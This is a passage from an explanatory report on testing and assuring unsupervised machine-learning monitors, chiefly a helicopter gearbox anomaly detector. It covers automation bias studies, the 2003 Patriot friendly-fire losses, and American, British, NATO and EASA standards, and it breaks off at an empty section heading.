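In the illustrative fleet, mechanics who made no mistakes would dismiss the monitor's 1,000 or so false alarms and confirm the 9 real ones. The tenth fault raised no alarm, so reviewing alarms cannot raise detection above 9 in 10. Only a check that does not depend on the alarms, such as routine inspection or the magnetic plug in the oil, can find that fault.

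Real mechanics may also miss some of the nine flagged faults because of alarm fatigue, the tendency to respond late, or not at all, to warnings that are usually false. With one real alarm in about 112, a mechanic who investigates 50 alarms has a 64 per cent chance of finding no fault at all, and one who ignored every alarm would be right more than 99 per cent of the time. Ignoring the monitor is a fairly reasonable response to that experience, and an order to stay alert probably won't change it much. If mechanics properly investigated only a random half of the alarms, they and the monitor together would catch 45 per cent of faults on average, although the monitor flags 90 per cent.

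A monitor that is usually right creates the opposite danger, automation bias, which is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the system gave no alert. The earlier rule that a lack of alerts can never cancel an inspection keeps inspections on schedule, but an inspector who sees a perfect health score may still look at the gearbox less carefully and miss the tenth fault too.

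### Experiments with the public and with cadets

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or an adversary, received advice said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little more tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those with the most. The finding for this last group is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered the survey's quiz questions about AI.

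Military evidence is newer and much smaller in scale. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran the same experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also young and had attended university. Each participant learned to recognise the aircraft by their wings and tails, then made ten identifications in 7 or 10 seconds each. The advice was right or wrong at random. A label described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

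| Result | West Point cadets | Comparable public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong AI advice, as a share of easier trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of easier trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |
| Switched when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Switched when the adviser was "still undergoing tests" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

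The first two rows differ because the first seems to include all the easier trials with AI advice, even those with correct advice. The second includes only trials with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, skill at the task and attitudes to AI. On either measure, the cadets made this error less than half as often as the public. Their training may be the reason, but Kahn and colleagues do not claim to have proved it, and fewer than half of the cadets they invited completed the survey.

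They interpret the third row as aversion to algorithms and conclude that both groups rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. That conclusion looks doubtful because the study defines following advice as switching to it, and the published counts suggest that the row includes people whose first answer was already correct and so had no reason to switch. Cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice aircraft correctly, so in many of the apparent rejections they may have already agreed with the advice.

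The cadets' response to the labels is more relevant to assurance. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was labelled well tested, while the public hardly distinguished between the two labels. The advisers labelled well tested were wrong as often as the others, so the label carried no information, although Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as well-calibrated trust. The cadets were relying on somebody else's claim about testing, which is sensible only when the claim is true. If a supplier overstates its test results, operators trained like the cadets may be the most likely to believe it.

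The results would probably be worse with a gearbox monitor. Participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and the main comparison uses only the easier trials, in which they could check the advice against visible features of the aircraft. A mechanic with an anomaly score may have neither advantage. Kahn and colleagues also could not measure errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to act when no advice came.

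A system's high accuracy may make human reviewers worse at catching its mistakes. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If so, improving a monitor would remove some of its mistakes but make people less likely to notice the rest.

### Do explanations improve decisions?

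An explanation can make people more confident in a system without helping them judge it. Kahn and colleagues, drawing partly on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that the best designs make users question the output and verify it independently. Simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Kahn and colleagues did not vary the explanations in their own experiment, so they could not measure the size of this effect.

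There is reason to expect this problem with unsupervised monitors. In the gearbox example, the tone of the gear teeth contributes the same share of the score for the steep turn as for the young crack. A mechanic who sees that tone highlighted may feel better informed but has no more reason to suspect a crack, because the highlight only restates the alarm. It would help more to show the engine torque and the recent trend, and to have the mechanic look at the magnetic plug, since any of these could provide evidence against the alarm.

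Experience can substitute for explanation if the system stays the same. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?*, a discussion card for British defence teams, summarises a distinction the researchers Heather Roff and David Danks draw between simple tools, which people can trust because they behave predictably, and systems that adapt, which people need to understand more deeply to trust. After a year with a monitor that has not changed, a mechanic has some idea what its alarms usually mean. Each update makes part of that knowledge obsolete, and if the monitor learns continuously, the mechanic may not know when this has happened.

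### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks and classifies objects by radar and launches missiles at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. This killed the Tornado's crew, Kevin Main and David Williams, and the Navy pilot, Nathan White, according to MIT Technology Review's *Preventing "Fratricide"* (2005).

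The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the RAF inquiry, gives the fullest account of the first loss. At 2.48 am local time, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight towards them. They sent the electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

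The inquiry found several causes for what happened in that minute. Patriot's criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types in use around the world, so they were broad enough to match a descending Tornado. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send the encrypted challenge, but it did not have the codes loaded for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery and lacked a wider picture of the airspace.

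Patriot crews were also trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training focused on generic threats instead of false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The published British recommendations include research into failures of the Tornado's identification equipment and closer coordination over airspace use. The commander who reviewed the inquiry added that every aircraft should complete an identification check with a ground authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warning should cover every kind of failure. The only published recommendation about Patriot itself is for British liaison officers to follow up on American action.

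Agreement between several reviewers adds little if they all depend on the same faulty classification. In the F/A-18 case, US Central Command found that operators at two Patriot batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

The Patriot crew's training, as well as automation bias, contributed to the Tornado's loss. Kahn and colleagues distinguish an individual's excessive trust in a system from an organisation's instruction to trust it more than is warranted, and the crew had been taught to trust theirs. People can also make things worse by overruling a machine. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification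 under extreme stress.

Patriot's criteria were programmed by people rather than learned, so the inquiry could examine them and call them too broad. Investigators of a learned monitor might find no such rule to criticise. Patriot also gave its crew a definite classification, which an anomaly detector does not. This did not prevent the crew from shooting down the Tornado, because a classification helps only if the reviewer has the time and information to test it.

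Several of the lessons apply however the software acquired its rules. Criteria meant for worldwide use may suit a particular theatre badly, as with the gearbox monitor in the desert. Operators need practice at recognising false alarms as well as real threats. A missing signal can also have more than one cause. The Patriot crew took the lack of a reply as a sign of an enemy, when the cause was probably a power failure. Similarly, a gearbox monitor may raise no alarm because the helicopter is healthy or because a sensor is dead. Engineers could send the monitor a test signal before each flight, much like the identification check after take-off, but this would show only that the monitor was working, not that it could detect an early crack.

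### How much time is there to review?

Current concern about review time centres on targeting, and the war against Iran has made it more urgent. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that US Central Command used the Maven system in that war to bring information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. Many analysts think shorter reviews of AI-derived targeting decisions increase the risk of error, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

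Critics at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. Witnesses also told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). However, Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of Israeli operators having only seconds to judge targets proposed by the Lavender system were probably incorrect. They think the system's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had agreed to accept.

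A gearbox monitor is a much easier case. If each alarm in the illustrative fleet takes 20 minutes to check, checking all 1,009 takes about 336 hours over 100,000 flights. A mechanic can usually do this on the ground, with tools that do not depend on the monitor. A pilot who receives the same alarm over the sea has far less time and cannot open the gearbox.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that tests of targeting systems should cover the operators, the interface and the pace of work as well as the model, because a model that does acceptably on a static benchmark may behave very differently when people must judge thousands of outputs in seconds. An army could apply this to gearboxes by slipping recordings of known faults into the mechanics' ordinary queue of alarms and counting how many they act on. To test for errors of omission, it could give inspectors a cracked gearbox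 with a reassuring health score and see whether they find the crack.

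## What current military and aviation standards require

The Pentagon wrote its test rules for AI mainly with supervised learning in mind, so test teams have to work out how the rules apply to a model like the gearbox monitor. Europe's civil aviation regulator addresses unsupervised learning directly, but would at first accept it only where a failure has minor consequences. Its rules do not bind armed forces. None of these documents sets a required detection rate for such a monitor or a minimum number of faulty gearboxes to test it on.

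### The Pentagon's test manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) governs operational and live-fire testing of AI. Operational testing checks whether a system works in realistic conditions for the troops who will use it. Live-fire testing of AI includes attempts to poison the data or evade the model. The manual took effect on 9 December 2024 and binds the whole department, and it applies to suppliers through their contracts. The Department of War's *DoW Issuances*, the official list under the department's new name, showed no changes to the manual in July 2026, six months after the Department of War (2026) issued a new AI strategy.

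The manual covers machine learning "with a focus on supervised learning applications as the most mature area". It excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and "other advanced types of AI" until test procedures for them mature. It lists unsupervised learning neither as covered nor as excluded. The more natural reading is that it covers Leonardo's gearbox monitor, because the manual's description of AI models starts with traditional linear models and the monitor uses principal component analysis, a linear technique from 1901. If unsupervised learning counted as an advanced type, the monitor would have no AI-specific test procedures. The exclusion for generative AI applies to large language models, even though developers pretrain them without human labels.

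Test teams and developers have to maintain four sets of data:

- **Training data** fit the model, and nobody may use them to evaluate its operational performance.
- **Validation data** come from the same population and help developers tune the model.
- **Test data** show what the finished model can do, and developers and testers share them.
- **Independent test data** have no example in common with the other sets, and developers never receive them.

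The independent set has to represent real operations and include unfamiliar and erroneous inputs. For the gearbox monitor, that could mean some desert flights and some recordings from a failing sensor. Withholding these data prevents a supplier from tuning the alarm threshold to catch every known fault in them.

The rule weakens the evidence a test can provide when faults are rare. Suppose the illustrative army has recordings of 10 different faulty gearboxes. If it used all 10 in one test and the monitor missed none, the army could claim with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor detects at least 74 per cent of such faults. If it put five in the shared test set and withheld the other five, a perfect result on the withheld five would support a claim of only 55 per cent at the same confidence.

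Unsupervised learning has an advantage here because the monitor needs no faults for training. The army could withhold all 10 natural faults and fill the shared set with healthy flights and artificial faults, since the manual allows synthetic data. But the developers would then have no natural faults to test their design on, so they might learn it was poor only when the monitor failed the independent test.

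The manual's definitions also assume labelled data. According to its glossary, a model learns from training data how input features relate to the "target variables" it tries to predict. K-means has no target variables, and an autoencoder's targets are its own inputs. More importantly, a test strategy must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. An army can train the monitor without knowing which gearboxes were faulty, but testers need that information to calculate any of these metrics.

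Some of the other requirements suit unlabelled data better. Testers can measure how closely the test flights resemble the training flights and real operating conditions. They must account for the possibility that repeated training on the same data will produce different models, as Locatello and colleagues found when they changed the random seed. They must also support timely detection of data drift and the ability to restore an earlier version of the software. For contracts, test organisations are to seek access to the supplier's training data, models and training settings, which would help an army that might otherwise receive only a finished product.

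Under the manual, the test organisation defines how much testing is adequate. One organisation could demand 29 faulty gearboxes and another could accept five, and both could comply.

### Advice on testing without ground truth

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more technical advice on testing systems still in development, but it is not binding. Unlike the manual, it defines unsupervised learning and names clustering and anomaly detection as common uses. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* kept by DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, listed no newer guide to AI testing in June 2026.

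For clustering, it describes two kinds of evaluation. External evaluation compares the clusters with known correct groups, which an army often lacks. Internal evaluation uses only the unlabelled data and the clusters themselves. One internal measure, the silhouette coefficient, compares an item's average distance *a* from the rest of its own cluster with its average distance *b* from the nearest other cluster:

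$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

For the invented radar pulse at 3.0 gigahertz, *a* is 0.1 and *b* is 6.3, so the score is 0.98 out of a maximum of 1. The average over all six pulses is also about 0.98, so the clusters are compact and far apart. But the score would be the same if both clusters came from harmless navigation radars. A poor score is also ambiguous because, according to the guidebook, without ground truth it can be hard to tell a poor algorithm from data that no algorithm could separate cleanly.

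The guidebook suggests labelling a small sample, so that testers can count the algorithm's errors on it, and trying the algorithm on similar problems with known answers. It also states that the clusters should stay much the same when testers add a little noise, insert a few erroneous points or transform the data, for instance by changing the units.

Changing the units of a measurement can change the groups that k-means finds. Suppose two radars transmit at 3 and 9 gigahertz, and each sends pulses that last 1 or 2 microseconds. The frequencies differ by 6 and the pulse lengths by 1, so k-means with two groups would separate the radars. If an engineer converts the pulse lengths to nanoseconds, they differ by 1,000, and k-means would group the pulses by length instead. Engineers can avoid this by putting the measurements on a common scale, but they then have to decide how much each measurement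 should count. A robustness test can show that the result depends on this decision, but not which choice suits the mission.

The guidebook's metrics for unsupervised learning are for clustering, so a team testing the gearbox monitor would have to borrow the metrics for classifiers, which count correct and false alarms against known labels. The manual also requires an independent test set, but the guidebook says that developers of unsupervised models usually do not divide their data in a meaningful way. A supplier following the usual practice might have trained its monitor on every available flight, and the army would then have to collect data from new flights for the test.

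Some suppliers will not let the government examine a model or query it separately from the rest of the product. In that case, the guidebook recommends testing the whole system for typical machine learning weaknesses, such as large changes in output after small changes in input. Testers should look for the worst performance as well as the average, because machine learning errors often do not follow a predictable statistical pattern.

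The most serious gap, which also affects supervised models, is in verification, validation and accreditation. A separate Pentagon instruction, DoDI 5000.61, requires all three for models. Accreditation is the official decision that a model is acceptable for a particular use. According to the guidebook, as of February 2025 nobody had published procedures or standards for doing this with machine learning models.

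### When the output can lead to an attack

DoD Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, has been binding policy in its present form since January 2023. Whether it applies depends on the weapon's function, not on how its software learned. It does not cover a gearbox monitor, but it would cover a program that clusters radar signals if a weapon used those clusters to select and engage targets without further action by an operator.

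According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, a panel must review an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. It checks that commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force, and that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. If the weapon cannot complete an attack within the time the commander intended, it must stop or obtain further orders. The panel also checks whether the planned tests, including tests under enemy interference, are sufficient given the possible consequences of an unintended attack.

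A second review, before fielding, checks that testers have done this work adequately and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct problems. A learned model may be hard to correct quickly. If it has grouped a hostile radar with a harmless one, retraining may separate them but also change how it groups signals it previously handled well. The army would have to repeat the earlier tests before relying on the correction, and an enemy could exploit the delay.

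### How closely engineers must examine the software

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's system safety standard, dates from May 2012 and was first amended in September 2023. Contractors must follow it when their contract requires it. Under the standard, how closely engineers must examine software depends on the worst accident the software could contribute to and how much control it has. These two factors together give a criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

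| Control that the software has | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: it acts, and nobody can intervene in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: others have time to intervene, or it displays information that requires immediate action | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: independent safeguards also protect against the hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: it informs a decision, but avoiding an accident does not depend on a response to it | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
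| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index sets the level of rigour, which is the work engineers must do. At index 4 they run safety-specific tests. At index 3 they test in more depth and also analyse the requirements and the architecture, which is how the software is divided into parts. Index 2 adds analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds analysis of the code. If a programme skips any of this work, it must record the gap as a risk, ranging from low at index 4 to high at index 1.

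A failing gearbox can kill everyone on board, so the severity for the monitor is catastrophic. If its alarms can only add inspections, the monitor is probably "influential" and gets index 3. The same software would get index 1 if it displayed a cockpit warning that required the pilot to land immediately. Using the monitor to cancel routine inspections would remove an independent safeguard, which should also raise the monitor's criticality. Under the standard, an army therefore has good reason to decide exactly how it will use a monitor before asking how much evidence the monitor needs.

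### From a requirement to the code

Code analysis works well when a reviewer can trace each safety requirement to the lines that implement it. For example, a requirement might be that a lamp must light when the oil stays above 120 degrees for five seconds. A reviewer can find both numbers in the code, check the comparison, and test just below and just above each limit.

Suppose the requirement is to warn of a cracked gear before the crack becomes dangerous. The density model from the earlier example calculates (tone − 6)²/2 + 0.92 and compares the result with a threshold. A reviewer can confirm that the code does this arithmetic correctly and that the 6 matches the average tone in the training flights. But no line in the code describes a crack, and the model scored an early crack lower than a healthy flight in bumpy air even though its arithmetic was correct.

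An autoencoder is even harder to review, because it may contain millions of learned numbers, few of which mean anything on their own. Another common check is to measure how much of the code the tests have run. This is also uninformative, because the software performs the same multiplications and additions for every flight, so scoring one ordinary flight can run almost every line of an autoencoder's code.

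The Department of Defense's manual notes that an AI system's logic comes from its training data rather than from a programmer. Supervised learning has this difficulty too, but its labels at least record which examples people regarded as cracks. An unsupervised monitor's training data may not express the requirement to detect cracks at all.

Much of the product remains ordinary software. Engineers can trace requirements to the code that checks the sensors, counts consecutive points beyond the threshold and displays the alarm. They can do the same for the rule that the absence of an alarm never cancels an inspection. For the learned part, they have to trace the requirement to test cases instead, such as recordings of cracked gears of different sizes in the independent test set. This is a reasonable substitute, but a reviewer can no longer settle the question by reading code and has to rely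 on statistical evidence, which depends on how many cracked gears the army has.

### Britain, NATO and the European Defence Agency

Britain's main rule is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*. The Ministry of Defence published its first part in November 2024 as a directive that its own organisations must follow. The directive covers a system's whole life and applies to AI in general, so there is no question whether it covers an unsupervised monitor, as there is under the American manual. Defence organisations must appoint senior officers who are accountable for the responsible use of AI. This clarifies who is accountable for a decision to use the monitor, but those officers still need engineers to tell them how reliable a detection rate based on ten faults is.

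NATO's 2021 AI strategy, revised in 2024, commits members to six principles of responsible use. The reliability principle calls for well-defined uses, and for testing and assurance within those uses throughout a system's life. This is close to Ashmore and colleagues' definition of assurance, and moving a monitor from a temperate base to the desert without new evidence would be hard to justify under it. But the principles are political commitments and do not set out a test procedure or distinguish between kinds of machine learning.

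The European Defence Agency, through which EU countries cooperate on military projects, published an advisory white paper, *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence*, in 2025. The agency also supports common military airworthiness requirements, which closely follow the civil ones and bind a country's forces only if that country adopts them. Civil rules can therefore influence military aircraft even where they are not legally binding.

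### What EASA asks of an unsupervised model

The second issue of EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, released in March 2024 (AIN, 2024), explicitly covers unsupervised learning. EASA expects to turn the paper's objectives into formal rules later. The paper is not yet definitive guidance, but EASA can apply it in individual certification projects.

Level 1 systems assist a person and Level 2 systems work with a person as a team. The objectives also apply to maintenance systems that help detect unsafe conditions in time, so they could cover a civil version of the gearbox monitor as a Level 1 system. The model must be frozen when EASA approves it and cannot continue to learn in service.

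EASA addresses the shortage of labels by requiring them only for testing. The applicant divides the data into separate training, validation and test sets, and people label only the test set. This preserves the main attraction of unsupervised learning, because the applicant does not have to label thousands of training flights. For the gearbox monitor, however, the difficult part is finding enough confirmed faults for a test, and the applicant must still do that.

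The paper also suggests that an applicant could label all the data, train a supervised model that mirrors the unsupervised one, and use the supervised model to help meet some objectives. This might help explain what the monitor has learned, but if the labels come from the monitor's own alarms, the supervised model will learn the monitor's mistakes as if they were correct. If mechanics independently label every flight, the army might do better to use the supervised model instead of the monitor.

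EASA expects two other tasks to be harder without labels. One is defining the operational design domain, because there are no labels to help identify the conditions that matter. EASA expects this to take more rounds of revision than in supervised learning and warns that outliers need careful study. In the gearbox example, if engineers removed steep turns from the training data as outliers, the monitor would probably raise an alarm at every steep turn. If they kept every unusual flight, they might teach it to accept a fault.

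The other task is to set performance requirements before training. An engineer can specify a maximum reconstruction error, for example, but may not know how it relates to missed cracks until the model is tested on labelled data.

EASA asks only applicants who use supervised learning for evidence that their training is reproducible, although unsupervised models can also depend heavily on the random seed. A separate objective on the stability of the learning algorithm largely fills this gap, since it covers random starting values and applies to both kinds of learning.

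### The lowest assurance levels

In civil aviation, how rigorously an item must be developed depends on the consequences of its failure. For hardware and software on aircraft, engineers use the item development assurance level (IDAL). Level A is for items whose failure could have catastrophic effects, B for hazardous effects, C for major ones and D for minor ones, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload. Air traffic systems have two numbered scales, the software assurance level (SWAL) and the assurance level (AL), on which 1 is the most demanding. All these levels describe the rigour of development, not a measured failure rate.

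The table shows how EASA lines up the three scales and what it would accept at first.

| IDAL | SWAL | AL | Supervised learning | Unsupervised learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| B | – | 2 | No | No |
| C | 2 | 3 | On aircraft only | No |
| – | 3 | 4 | Yes | No |
| D | 4 | 5 | Yes | Yes |

EASA excludes all machine learning from the most critical items, citing limited experience and a lack of ways to show compliance. It restricts unsupervised learning further, partly because applicants may find it harder to provide generalisation bounds.

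Engineers can often assign an item a lower assurance level when other, independent items protect against the same failure. EASA would not allow this for items within a machine learning component. An applicant could not install two unsupervised monitors and argue that each needs less rigour because of the other. This is sensible if both monitors learned from the same flights, since they might well miss the same crack.

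A monitor that only adds inspections could plausibly qualify for level D, because routine inspection continues if the monitor fails. This assumes that inspectors stay as careful when the monitor reports a healthy gearbox. A monitor that replaced an inspection could contribute to a fatal accident, so it would almost certainly need a higher level. EASA's limit therefore has much the same effect as the earlier rule that the monitor can only add inspections. It offers little help to an army that wants the monitor to replace inspections, because EASA has not established what evidence would justify unsupervised learning at level C or above.

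EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in NPA 2025-07, which responds to the EU's AI Act. EASA's public summary mentions neither unsupervised learning nor the limit, so it gives no sign that the agency has relaxed its position. EASA's *More information on the concept paper consultation* also presents a proposed third issue of the concept paper.

The agency expects industry standards to supply some of the missing methods. The main candidate is ED-324/ARP6983, which the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE are developing together. It was still in preparation when the concept paper appeared in 2024. Drafts have focused on supervised models that stop learning before they enter service, so the standard may at first have limited use for an unsupervised monitor.

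None of these civil rules binds an army, because EU aviation law does not apply to aircraft on military operations and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. An army could still write EASA's objectives into a contract. The requirement for a frozen model would go beyond the American rules, because the Pentagon's manual allows for systems that change as they learn in service and calls for testers to describe how the systems' behaviour changes.

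## The evidence needed before deployment

Existing standards leave the approving authority to decide how much evidence is enough, so an army must decide for itself what to demand before it relies on a gearbox monitor. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) offers a structure for this by explaining how to build an assurance case step by step while engineers develop the model. It is mainly for supervised learning, so several steps have to change when there are no labels. Helicopters also provide a precedent. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes two trials of an unsupervised vibration monitor in service, and the US Army has rules for deciding when a monitor may replace scheduled maintenance.

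### Adapting AMLAS to data without labels

AMLAS divides the work into six stages, and engineers return to an earlier stage whenever a later one exposes a problem. At the end of each stage, they add to the assurance case by filling in a standard diagram. This takes a lot of documentation. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a worked example for a car's pedestrian emergency brake, lists 34 separate pieces of evidence.

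York researchers have already adapted the method once. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, kept the first stage as it was. But a reinforcement learner generates its own data by trial and error, so they replaced the three data sets that AMLAS requires with plans for training, internal testing and verification. Unsupervised learning needs different changes, because the data sets remain and only the labels are missing. One possible adaptation looks like this:

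| AMLAS stage | What engineers produce | Change when there are no labels |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Safety requirements for the component within its system | None |
| Safety requirements | Measurable performance and robustness | Define both by confirmed faults, because the training objective does not mention faults |
| Data management | Development, internal test and verification data | Label only the test and verification data; show that the training gearboxes were healthy |
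| Model learning | A record of design choices, and internal test results | Add repeated training runs |
| Verification | Independent tests on hidden data | Add checks for shortcuts |
| Deployment | Integration tests and a log of errors | Add strip reports, because a missed fault leaves no trace in the output |

### What the monitor is for and how it can do harm

The first stage defines what the monitor does and where the army may use it. "The monitor detects gearbox faults" is too broad to test. Suppose all ten known faults in the illustrative fleet are cracked gears. A claim that fits this evidence might be that the monitor flags growing gear cracks early enough for mechanics to act, and that its alarms can only add inspections. The claim would apply to one type of helicopter, in cruise flight, at air temperatures from −10 to 35 °C, with the original vibration recorder. It would not cover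 bearing faults, desert operations or new recorders until there is evidence about them.

A statement this precise also helps when plans change. *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (Lange, Coronado and colleagues, 2024) is a US Navy presentation that builds on AMLAS. To decide whether a model suits a new operation, it suggests asking whether the environment lies within the training distribution. If it doesn't, the next questions are whether some other argument allows for the difference and whether more data could settle the matter.

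Engineers then trace how each kind of error could hurt somebody. A missed crack can bring down the helicopter, and a false alarm can be dangerous if mechanics open a sound gearbox and reassemble it wrongly. During the CAA trials, a short circuit in a sensor cable caused needless work on a tail rotor. A dead sensor is a separate hazard if the display shows the gearbox as healthy.

In the second stage, engineers translate these concerns into something they can measure. In one of AMLAS's road examples, recognising a pedestrian becomes a rule about the box that the software draws around the person. The box may be at most 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest one that fits. For the gearbox monitor, the requirements might be (the numbers are illustrative):

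- The monitor flags at least 90 per cent of gear cracks 20 flight hours or more before the gearbox would fail.
- It flags no more than 1 per cent of healthy flights at any base.
- Both figures hold at every temperature and load in the operational design domain.
- If a sensor fails, the display shows within one flight that there is no valid reading.

The 20 hours depend on how often mechanics collect the data. *Aeronautical Design Standard 79-A Handbook* (Cruce and Lewis, 2010) describes the US Army's handbook for maintenance based on an aircraft's measured condition. Normally, a part's calculated fatigue life limits how far the Army can extend the time between overhauls. Engineers may exceed that limit only if a monitor reliably detects the fault and the fault cannot progress to failure within two data downloads. If mechanics download data every 10 flight hours, the warning must come more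 than 20 hours before failure. Leonardo's monitor gave 24 hours on average, so some of its warnings may have come too late for such a schedule.

The authority should not accept a low reconstruction error as a substitute, since none of the four requirements follows from it.

### Adding a monitor or replacing an inspection

According to Hawkins and colleagues, a learned component may need less evidence when conventional components protect against the same hazard. The gearbox example shows how large the difference can be. The table shows how many of the 10 illustrative faults the army finds if mechanics confirm every flagged fault and inspectors stay as careful as before. When the monitor is used alongside routine inspection, the total depends on how many faults they both find.

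| Faults the monitor flags (illustrative) | Found if the army adds the monitor to inspection | Found if the monitor replaces inspection |
|---|---|---|
| 9, as in the test | 9 or 10 | 9 |
| 6, about the lowest rate compatible with the test | 6 to 10 | 6 |
| 3, as in the harsher of the two deserts | 5 to 8 | 3 |
| None, because a sensor is dead | 5 | 0 |

If the army keeps inspecting, it finds at least 5 faults however bad the monitor is. The supplier then mainly has to show that false alarms do little harm and that inspectors do not become less careful. It should also show that the monitor is useful, but an error in that estimate wastes money and working time without reducing existing protection. A supplier who wants to replace inspection has to show that the monitor finds more than 5 faults in every condition the fleet will meet. The test result, even at its most pessimistic, meets that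 requirement in familiar conditions. The danger is that the monitor will fall short in conditions the test did not cover.

Other sensors reduce the burden only if they respond to different signs of damage. In 2002, mechanics removed the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter after a warning of metal chips in the oil, and found a large crack in one of the gears. The helicopter's existing vibration monitor had raised no alert. According to the CAA, the chip sensor detected the damage by luck. Such a crack normally sheds no metal, but a secondary crack happened to release a fragment. An assurance case that relies on the chip sensor should state which faults produce chips.

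The army also needs a safe fallback for when the monitor stops working or its users stop trusting it. Cruce and Lewis report that the US Army does not intend to make such monitors critical to flight, and that a helicopter must be allowed to fly when its monitor is broken. If the monitor only supplements existing inspections, the army can simply continue them. Falling back is much harder once the monitor has replaced some of the scheduled maintenance. Suppose the army relies on the monitor to extend the time between gearbox overhauls from 1,000 to 2,000 flight hours, and then finds a serious flaw in it. Every gearbox that has flown more than 1,000 hours since its last overhaul would then be overdue, and that could be half the fleet.

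### Where the training data came from

Unlabelled data may leave the desired output only implicit, as Ashmore and colleagues note, so evidence about the data matters more than in supervised learning. AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In supervised learning, accuracy largely concerns the labels, and balance concerns the number of examples in each class. For the gearbox monitor, accuracy depends on whether the supposedly healthy gearboxes were healthy, and engineers have to balance the data across aircraft, seasons and loads.

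The developers of the CAA's detector assumed that some of their data were bad. GE Aviation built the detector between 2004 and 2009 with the operator Bristow Helicopters, whose European fleet had 15 Super Pumas of one type at the start. The detector used a mixture of bell curves to estimate how densely past readings lay in each region. The historical records were bound to contain unknown anomalies, because repair shops gave little feedback on the gearboxes they opened and many sensor faults had gone unnoticed. The software therefore created more clusters than it needed and removed those that did not represent the fleet as a whole. Engineers normally set it to remove the influence of 1 or 2 per cent of the data, but they chose 8 per cent for these records.

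This kind of cleaning may fail if a fault is widespread. In the first trial, the detector missed damage to tail rotor bearings that the older monitor had flagged. A change of grease had damaged bearings on other aircraft too, and the investigators suspected that related data in the training set had made the readings look normal. They also considered a simpler explanation, that one abnormal reading had too little effect on a model that combined eight. New models that used only the shaft-related readings flagged the case.

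The army in this example should require a log of every aircraft, gearbox and recorder the data came from, who handled the data, and what the supplier removed and why. It can also take apart some of the gearboxes that supplied the training data when they next come in for overhaul. If mechanics chose thirty at random and found no faults, that would support a claim that fewer than about one in ten was faulty. This would give some reassurance, but much less than a supplier's description of the gearboxes as "healthy" suggests.

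### Testing what the model learned

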